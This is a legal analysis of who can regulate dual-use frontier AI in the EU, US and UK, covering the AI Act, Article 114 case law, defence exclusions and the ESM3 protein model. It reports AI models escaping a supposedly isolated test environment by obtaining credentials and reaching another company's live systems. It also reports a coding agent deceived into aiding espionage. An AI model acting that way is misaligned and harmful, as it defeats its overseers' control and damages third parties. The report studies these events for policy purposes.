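# Legal competence and gaps in the regulation of dual-use frontier AI

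## Dual-use AI capabilities and the legal powers of regulators

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples. A general-purpose model is not built for one task. The same model can translate letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot list in advance everything users will ask of it.

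Some abilities of frontier AI models are dual-use, meaning that they serve civilian ends and also military or otherwise harmful ones. The term comes from export control, where many governments require licences for certain physical goods and for software such as encryption. A regulator needs legal power over these abilities before it can set policy for them, and a public body can act only on the subjects that its founding law gives it. One body has power over trade within a market, another over exports and another over defence, and a single ability of a model may fall under several of these powers or under none.

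### Software flaws and biological weapons

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading private files or running commands. An exploit is code that uses the mistake. Defenders and attackers both start by looking for vulnerabilities, which takes the same skills. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker breaks in. Even a working exploit proves little about its author's purpose, because security teams write exploits to show sceptical vendors that a flaw is real.

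Attackers and defenders both made more use of AI in 2026. In November, Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with speeding up the discovery and repair of flaws, and noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that his main message was a warning that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a new scale. At that point officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined cheap open models with software designed for red teaming (mock attacks authorised by a network's owner). They exploited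 only familiar weaknesses, but AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

A developer cannot easily tell attackers from legitimate security testers by asking what they want. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive security testing, then used it for an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical tasks. A model that refused every such request would have stopped the operators, but it would also have turned away the real testers they were imitating.

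*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the same difficulty. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, restricting harmful cyber uses can slow defensive work, such as building agents that find flaws before attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, a rule that only law-abiding users obey would widen the imbalance.

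Biology is the second example. Advice on growing a pathogen or fixing a failed laboratory procedure helps a vaccine researcher, but it could also help someone who wants a weapon. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. This evidence is weaker than the cyber evidence, because failing to rule out such help does not show that the models can provide it. A laboratory can build a computer network and let a model attack it, but nobody can responsibly test whether a novice could complete a biological weapon with a model's help.

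### The Zero Energy test of December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through without human help. Models have improved quickly on them. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but that none could finish it. In April the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step range in three of ten attempts, and estimated that the same work would take humans 20 hours. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it.

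The next range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that both of these OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

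| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

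The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not describe the publicly available versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other conditions. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching, so the test gives no evidence on whether a model could escape notice. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The models also had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

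The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can find and chain together unknown routes through a hardened network once they have a foothold in it, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows what a model can do on one range but does not show the upper limit of its abilities.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top tier of its own safety framework, and AISI considers that its test results support that rating. The rating and the results create legal duties only if a law attaches consequences to them, and a public body must have the power to enforce that law.

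### Where a public body gets its powers

Competence, in the legal sense, is the power of a public body to act on a given subject. The treaty article or statute from which a law or agency draws that power is called its legal basis. A measure without a legal basis can be challenged in court, even if it is sensible and addresses a grave danger.

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the competences that the member states have conferred on it by treaty, and they keep all the others. Under Article 4, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. EU lawmakers who want to act on a security danger must therefore find a treaty article that covers at least part of it. For the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, they relied mainly on the power to regulate the internal market.

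The US Constitution gives Congress power over listed subjects, including defence and commerce with foreign nations and among the states, and reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people. According to an analysis on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Congress delegates parts of its power to agencies through "organic statutes", which fix the scope of each agency's jurisdiction. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department runs export controls on dual-use goods but has no general mandate to make technology safe.

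State legislatures do not depend on a list of granted powers. They can legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents on almost any subject, unless federal law overrides them or the Constitution forbids it. They therefore have broader power than the federal government to regulate a dangerous product, but they govern less territory and have little say over defence and foreign affairs. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, described the American rules as a patchwork in which binding state laws on AI mostly protected consumers and civil rights.

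In Britain, Parliament can legislate on any subject, but regulators can compel a company to act only if a statute gives them the power.

### Four questions that decide whether a rule reaches a risk

Legal competence determines who may make a rule, but whether the rule applies to a particular danger depends on its wording. Four questions cover most of the important issues.

1. **What object does it cover?** A rule might apply to a model, to the service through which people use it, or to an exploit that it writes. It might apply only to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The choice has large effects. A provider can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, or withdraw it altogether. It cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded. Those weights may be quite capable: Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot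 AI, completed AISI's 32-step range once in ten attempts in July 2026.

2. **What act triggers it?** Possible triggers include a sale, an export, a break-in or an accident. Definitions do much of the work here. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the whole duty hinges on what counts as one.

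3. **Which persons and what territory does it bind?** The developer, the user and the victim of an attack may be in different countries.

4. **Which purposes does it exclude?** Many AI laws leave out military uses. Cheverton argues that the boundaries of such exclusions are porous at best when the technology is dual-use, because rules on the civilian model also shape what armed forces can buy.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

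A rule on AI models would cover the models in this case, while a rule on exploit code would cover only the code they wrote. The triggering act is harder to place, because a test is neither a sale nor an export. Unauthorised access, the trigger in computer-crime law, seems to fit, but the main American and British offences also require intent, and OpenAI had apparently meant the attack to stay inside the test. As for persons and territory, American law binds OpenAI, whereas a European rule would need some link to the EU, such as the supply of the model there. The purpose was evaluation, so a law that exempts research and testing before release might not apply. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that regulators focus on the terms on which companies release models and give too little attention to how people deploy and contain them.

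### Three situations that all go by the name of "gap"

According to Cheverton, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has counted more than 930 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. Even so, people speak of a regulatory gap, by which they may mean any of three different things.

Sometimes no regulator has the legal power to oversee a dual-use AI capability. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a full US system for tracking and licensing frontier models and the hardware behind them, and concludes that it would almost certainly require new legislation. An agency cannot close a gap of this kind itself. A legislature has to act, and in the EU the member states might even have to amend the treaties.

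In other cases an authority has the legal power to act but has not used it. The same memorandum identified existing statutes and regulations that could partly address dual-use capabilities, including export rules, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, and the advocacy group Governing for Impact argued more broadly that federal agencies have powers they have not used, and the latter's director spoke of "untapped power" across the agencies. The remedy in such cases is for officials to decide to use their existing powers, though their reasons for not doing so may be good or bad.

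Finally, a regulator's power may be legally doubtful. In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supplies for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Critics argued that the statute did not authorise this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. Agencies that read old statutes broadly now face a greater risk of losing in court, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide what a statute permits without deferring to the agency's reading. A doubtful power can still be effective for a time, since a company may comply with an order rather than fight it in court.

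The claim that dual-use AI capabilities are "unregulated" has to be tested against all three possibilities in each jurisdiction. It may be true of Zero Energy-style hacking ability in one sense and false in another, and only the first sense always calls for a new law.

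## What the European Union can regulate as internal-market law

The EU treaties contain no article on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers) based the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, with an article on personal data as an additional basis for a few rules on policing. They used Article 114 again in July 2026 to amend the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 114 gives the EU power to remove obstacles to trade between member states. Whether the EU can act against a model that helps people break into networks or design pathogens therefore depends on how far it can use this power to address such dangers.

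### The steps of Article 114

Under Article 114, the Parliament and the Council may adopt measures to harmonise national laws (bring them closer together) if the object of those measures is the establishment and functioning of the internal market. The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, calls this a functional competence because the article specifies a purpose but no subject matter. It can cover toys, medicines, chemicals and AI models.

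The Court of Justice, which rules on the validity of EU laws, has developed a test with roughly four steps.

1. National laws differ, or will probably come to differ.
2. The differences obstruct free movement or appreciably distort competition.
3. The EU measure genuinely helps to remove or prevent the problem.
4. If so, lawmakers may let other aims, such as health or security, shape the content of the common rules. Article 114(3) even obliges the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health and safety.

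Disputes are mostly about whether a measure really helps trade. The leading case concerned cigarettes.

### Tobacco Advertising (C-376/98)

In 1998 EU lawmakers adopted a directive banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty forbade them to harmonise national laws for the sake of public health, so they presented the ban as an internal-market measure. Germany sued, and in October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the whole directive.

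In the judgment, which the research centre CVCE reproduces, the Court held that a general power to regulate the market would contradict the principle of conferred powers. An "abstract risk" of obstacles was also not enough, because it would leave judges almost nothing to review. Newspapers cross borders and national rules on tobacco advertisements were growing stricter, so a common rule for the press could have been lawful, even though no country was yet turning foreign papers away. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays did nothing to help trade. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules, and it had no clause guaranteeing that products which met its terms could circulate freely.

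Germany had argued that the directive's "centre of gravity" was public health, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground. It held that once a measure meets the market conditions, public health may be "a decisive factor" in the lawmakers' choices. The lawmakers then passed a narrower directive covering the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, which Germany challenged and lost in 2006. According to the Tobacco Control Laws case summary *Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament*, the Court accepted that the new directive removed obstacles to trade while ensuring a high level of health protection.

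AI rules under Article 114 must concern something that people trade across borders, and companies that comply should get access to the whole market. A model that customers in all 27 member states use through the same online interface is a much better candidate for such rules than advertising on ashtrays, which was covered by the tobacco advertising directive that the Court of Justice annulled in 2000.

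### ENISA (C-217/04), Short Selling (C-270/12) and a central enforcer

Common rules may also need a common body to apply them. In 2004 lawmakers set up the European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA), which advised governments and companies on network security. Britain, then a member state, argued that the power to harmonise laws did not extend to creating an agency that gave non-binding advice. The Court disagreed in 2006. It held that lawmakers may choose how to harmonise laws, and may create a body to support harmonisation if the body's tasks are closely linked to the subject of the harmonising laws. ENISA met this condition because its work supported the EU's existing telecoms directives.

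Article 114 could likewise be the legal basis for an EU institute that tests frontier models, since the institute would support the AI Act. That basis would be harder to defend for an institute that studied AI threats in general without supporting any EU rules.

Short Selling went further because it concerned binding orders. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to prohibit or restrict the practice in an emergency. Britain objected that orders to individual traders were not harmonisation and that the agency had too much discretion. In 2014 the Court rejected both arguments. It accepted that lawmakers may give an EU body such powers where the task calls for technical expertise and a quick response. The agency could take only temporary measures, and only when a threat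 to financial markets or stability had cross-border implications and national regulators had failed to deal with it adequately.

EU lawmakers could legally give an independent agency the power to stop the sale of a dangerous AI model if they set precise conditions for using that power. A mandate to ban whatever the agency considered too risky would probably be unlawful. The AI Office largely avoids this problem because it is a department of the Commission, and Article 88 of the AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission itself.

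### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This wording ties the definition to Article 114 and counts harm to the public as an impact on the market.

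The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). According to the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on the criteria in Annex XIII or update the threshold. Training compute is easy to count before a model is tested, but it is a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is.

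Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from its development, placing on the market or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. This protection matters because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards.

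The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a drafting process with independent experts. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must analyse:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers for people who want such weapons;
- cyber offence, including automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits;
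- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same risks.

Internal-market law therefore covers the hacking ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the Zero Energy test, help with biological weapons, and models that escape human control. A provider that sells such a model in the EU must address all three risks, although the Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

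The Act sets no maximum level of risk, and under the Code each company writes its own criteria for what risk it will accept. The Code is also voluntary. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records the lawmakers' view that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance.

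### Information, evaluation, recall and fines

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In the current official text, Articles 91 to 93 set out its powers and Article 101 provides for fines.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the provider's documentation and further information | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
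| 92 | Evaluate the model through an API (a software interface) or other means, including source code | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Ask the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
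| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or ignored a request |

A provider that ignores a "request" under Articles 91 to 93 risks a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, even though that is the harsher measure. But EU law generally requires proportionality, so it would be risky for the Commission to order a recall without comparable evidence.

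*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid system in which member states enforce most rules on AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, but enforcement for frontier models did not depend on them.

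The Omnibus has since given the AI Office exclusive powers over many AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. Under the text on EUR-Lex, officials investigating such systems can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and seal rooms. These inspection powers do not extend to the rules on models themselves, so an official who suspects a breach of Article 55 still has to rely on documents, interviews in a "structured dialogue" and access to the model.

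### Do rules against catastrophic misuse stretch Article 114?

Critics have long accused EU lawmakers of "competence creep", or using their internal-market powers to legislate in fields that the treaties left to member states. Marušić examines this charge with respect to fundamental rights and concludes that the AI Act may strain the limits of Article 114 if protecting rights is its core aim rather than a by-product of building the market.

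The same argument applies with more force to catastrophic misuse. A duty to stop a model from helping with a biological attack serves public security, and its effect on trade seems secondary. The evidence of diverging national laws was also thin. Recital 3 of the Act mentions that some member states had explored national rules on AI, but not rules on AI-assisted weapons. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct, without sanctions at first, for the developers of large models. The critic may question which obstacles to trade the Act was preventing if the three largest economies in the Union did not want binding rules.

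The Court requires little proof of future obstacles, which partly answers the objection. The obstacles must be likely, but as Marušić notes, the Court held in a 2015 case on seal products that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it. Lawmakers did not have to name the countries that were about to legislate. If one country had required a dangerous-capability test before release and another had not, the difference would also have affected a single product sold in both. That is a much stronger link to trade than the advantages the Court dismissed as "remote and indirect" in Tobacco Advertising, such as the economies of scale of advertising agencies in lenient countries.

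The Court has also upheld market laws with obvious security aims. In 2017, after terrorist attacks in Paris and elsewhere, lawmakers tightened the EU directive on firearms. The Czech Republic challenged the changes, arguing that their real purpose was to fight crime. The Court dismissed the challenge in 2019 (case C-482/17), reasoning that lawmakers who had already harmonised the trade in guns could adapt the rules to protect public safety. Article 114 is also the basis for EU rules on chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home. Those rules restrict who may buy the chemicals, which is quite similar to restricting who may get a model's help with a pathogen.

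Two cases on personal data help to locate the limit of the internal-market power. In 2006 the Court annulled a decision that had used this power to approve transfers of airline passengers' data to the American authorities, because the transfers were for public security and law enforcement. In 2009 it upheld, on the same legal basis, a directive that made telecoms companies store data for use against serious crime, because the directive regulated the companies' own conduct and left police access to national law. The Court later annulled the directive on the separate ground that it violated privacy. Article 55 falls within the limit because it regulates how companies test and protect products they sell. A rule on how intelligence services should respond to an AI-assisted attack would fall outside it.

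On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection, at least for models on the market. No court has yet decided the question. Member states had two months after publication to challenge the Act directly, and that period ended in 2024. A company could still raise the issue when contesting a fine. Its case would be stronger if the Commission had applied the Act to a model that its developer never offered to anyone, because the link to trade is weakest there.

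### How a common rule can block national ones

Harmonisation limits member states that want to regulate further. Article 114 falls under shared competence, so member states may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. When an EU law settles a matter completely, which lawyers call maximum harmonisation, national authorities must set aside conflicting national rules and admit products that comply with the EU law. This effect is called pre-emption. It follows from the reasoning in Tobacco Advertising, where one of the directive's defects was that it left member states free to adopt stricter rules.

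In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned that the Commission's first proposal would pre-empt national rules on far more AI systems than it regulated. Most of its duties applied to high-risk systems, but its stated scope was all AI systems. Member states might therefore lose the power to restrict thousands of products on which the EU had placed no requirements. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a "cliff edge" and suggested that the Act might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it.

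Their analysis concerns the 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Article 1 of the final Act specifically describes harmonised rules for "the placing on the market" of such models. A French law requiring an extra biosecurity test before a company could sell a frontier model in France would probably conflict with the Act. A law punishing people for using the model to attack hospitals would not, because it regulates the attacker's conduct rather than the sale of the model.

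The treaty's exceptions fit this subject badly. Under Article 114(4), a member state may ask the Commission for permission to keep an existing national rule on grounds that include public security. Under Article 114(5), a new national rule must concern the environment or the working environment, rest on new scientific evidence and respond to a problem specific to that state. Public security is not a permitted ground for a new rule. A government that learned in December 2026 how well the newest models could hack would therefore have to persuade the Commission to act or rely on its own responsibility for national security.

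Pre-emption benefits developers by giving them one set of rules, and it lets the Commission build expertise that few national regulators could afford. But if the Commission is slow or reluctant to enforce Article 55, no national authority can step in to fine a provider that breaches it.

### ESM3, a biological model outside the category

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for medicine, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) warns that it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

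They divided an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing, building, learning from tests and weaponising. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective, and they did not test them in experiments. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger. EvolutionaryScale also removed data on viruses and on listed toxins from the training data for the version that anyone can download. The case is therefore better evidence of a legal gap than of an imminent threat.

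Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other systems or applications. ESM3 meets the last condition. The other two depend on whether many different tasks within protein science are enough, and the Act does not define generality. The recitals, which are explanatory and not binding, suggest different answers. Recital 98 counts models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the examples in Recital 99 work with text, sound, images and video rather than proteins.

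Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. A model meets the guidelines' indicative test if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects, which no other type of output does. ESM3 does not meet the test because it generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as falling outside the category.

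Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, ten times the guidelines' figure of 10^23. That number is almost certainly for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (unit of data) processed. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, so with the 771 billion tokens they report, it would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the guidelines' figure. This version, which is free to download and worries them most, would therefore probably fail the test on compute as well as on language. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through an interface with safety filters.

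The EU can regulate biological models under Article 114, because companies sell them across borders and a common rule on testing them or screening their users would resemble the existing rules on ingredients for explosives. The gap comes from the wording of the AI Act, which makes generality a condition for systemic risk even though a specialised tool can be dangerous within its speciality. The Act leaves open whether biological models are general enough to qualify, and the guidelines suggest that they probably are not. However, the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission can rewrite them on its own.

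Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission do so and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), the route for models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Annex XIII gives this proposal some support, because its criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. The designation could still be challenged, since Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models and a court might read "generality" as narrowly as the guidelines do. An amendment that let the Commission designate dangerous models regardless of their generality would be harder to challenge but would take longer. Lawmakers would also have to consider Article 2(6), which exempts models developed solely for scientific research and development. ESM3's commercial licences suggest that it serves other purposes too, but the developers of many biological tools could claim the exemption.

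A member state that did not want to wait might try to regulate ESM3 on its own. If the bare model is not a general-purpose one, the Act's rules on models do not cover it, and national lawmakers may have some room to act within the treaty's rules on free movement. But a model with a user interface, such as EvolutionaryScale's online service, generally counts as an AI system. The Act harmonises the marketing of AI systems even where it imposes hardly any duties on them, so a national restriction on the service could fail for the reason Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave in 2021.

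## Exclusions for defence and national security

EU lawmakers excluded defence and national security from the AI Act. The EU treaties required part of this exclusion, and the lawmakers chose the rest. The exclusion is hard to apply to dual-use models because a hospital, an intelligence service and a weapons manufacturer may all buy the same model.

### Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union

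Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of its member states, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. It also provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". It does not reserve law and order to member states in this way, so the EU can legislate on police work, as it does in parts of the AI Act.

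Under Title V of the same treaty, member states run a common security and defence policy, mostly by unanimous decision, and legislative acts are ruled out. A regulation on how armies fight with AI would therefore have no obvious legal basis. The EU can still regulate trade in military goods under internal-market law, as it did in 2009 with directives on defence procurement and on moving defence products between member states. The treaties therefore restrict EU legislation on military and intelligence activities much more clearly than legislation on the products companies sell to armed forces and intelligence services.

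### The wording of Article 2(3)

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* contains three rules:

- The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law. It must not affect the member states' competences concerning national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work.
- The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as anyone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
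- Nor does it apply to systems that nobody supplies in the Union, if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes.

"Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying it to its first user, or starting to use it oneself.

The exclusion depends on the purpose for which AI is used, whatever type of organisation is involved. The Act can therefore exclude a private company's use of AI to analyse messages for an intelligence agency, but it covers a missile manufacturer's use of AI to rank job applicants.

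The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion a great deal. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give the example of a company that offers a facial recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. The Act covers law enforcement, so the company must comply with it. The guidelines call such a system "dual use", but the term is narrower here than in export law because it depends on the purposes for which the company supplies the system rather than on everything the system could do. If the company offered an identical system only to armies, the sale would fall outside the Act.

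The words "in so far" allow lawyers to treat a single system as covered by the EU AI Act as a product but outside it when a particular customer uses it. *Recital 24* confirms that armed forces may use a civilian system without bringing that use under the Act. A military use can hardly remove the whole system from the Act, although the recital's last sentence has that effect if read literally. A supplier could then escape its duties by finding one military customer, and the same recital requires suppliers of mixed-purpose systems to comply.

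Lawmakers arrived at this wording in stages. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and the Slovenian presidency of the Council then added national security. In *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected that nobody can establish in advance that a technology is exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security product, but law enforcement agencies allegedly also used and abused it.

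The final text of the AI Act partly addresses this objection by dropping the word "developed" and basing the exclusion on the purpose of each supply or use of the system. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which covers the security of connected products, instead exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence. A manufacturer can apply that test once, when it makes the product. Under the AI Act, the result can change with each new customer, which makes the exclusion harder to abuse but also harder to predict. Neither test prevents a government from calling an ordinary police operation a matter of national security.

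### AI systems and AI models

The exemption for military and security purposes in Article 2 of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or targeting software, and a model is the component inside it that does the processing. The same article's exemptions for scientific research and for work before release cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers could have used that phrase to exempt military models too. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 attach to general-purpose models themselves, so on a literal reading they would apply even to a model sold only to armies.

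A court might hesitate to apply the regulation's chapter on models to a model built for defence, partly because it would be strange to exempt a weapon but regulate the model inside it. The rule on national security competences also limits the whole regulation, including that chapter. If a defence ministry commissioned a model and the Commission demanded the documentation, the ministry could argue that the demand interfered with its responsibility for national security. It could also cite Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

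Lawmakers may not have expected anyone to train a general-purpose model for a single military customer. The dispute matters little for commercial frontier models because their providers also sell them to civilians. Under either reading, these providers have placed their models on the market for purposes that the Act covers, so Articles 53 and 55 apply.

### Military systems in civilian use

Under Recital 24, a military system that someone uses for other purposes, "temporarily or permanently", comes within the Act. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify likewise says in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that even brief civilian use is enough. The recital makes the organisation that uses the system for the new purpose responsible for ensuring that it complies, unless it already does. If an army lent its drone surveillance software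 to a city's police for a weekend summit, for example, that responsibility would fall to the police.

That organisation did not build the software and may have no access to its training records. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or what they assumed. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that a repurposed military system would usually count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, but they find no clear guarantee that anyone will do this.

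In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, the police in this example would mainly have to comply with the Act's prohibitions, such as the limits on live facial recognition in public places.

The EU itself funds some of the military systems that might cross over into civilian use. Besliu describes two European Defence Fund projects: FaRADAI, which received €18 million to develop AI for military environments where data are scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Civilian reuse of EU-GUARDIAN seems quite plausible, because hospital networks need much the same defence as military ones. But no EU institution tracks these systems after the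 projects end, and a Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the Fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". The article is good evidence that nobody is checking, but weak evidence of harm so far, since Besliu reports no case in which a system from either project entered civilian use unlawfully.

### One model, four customers

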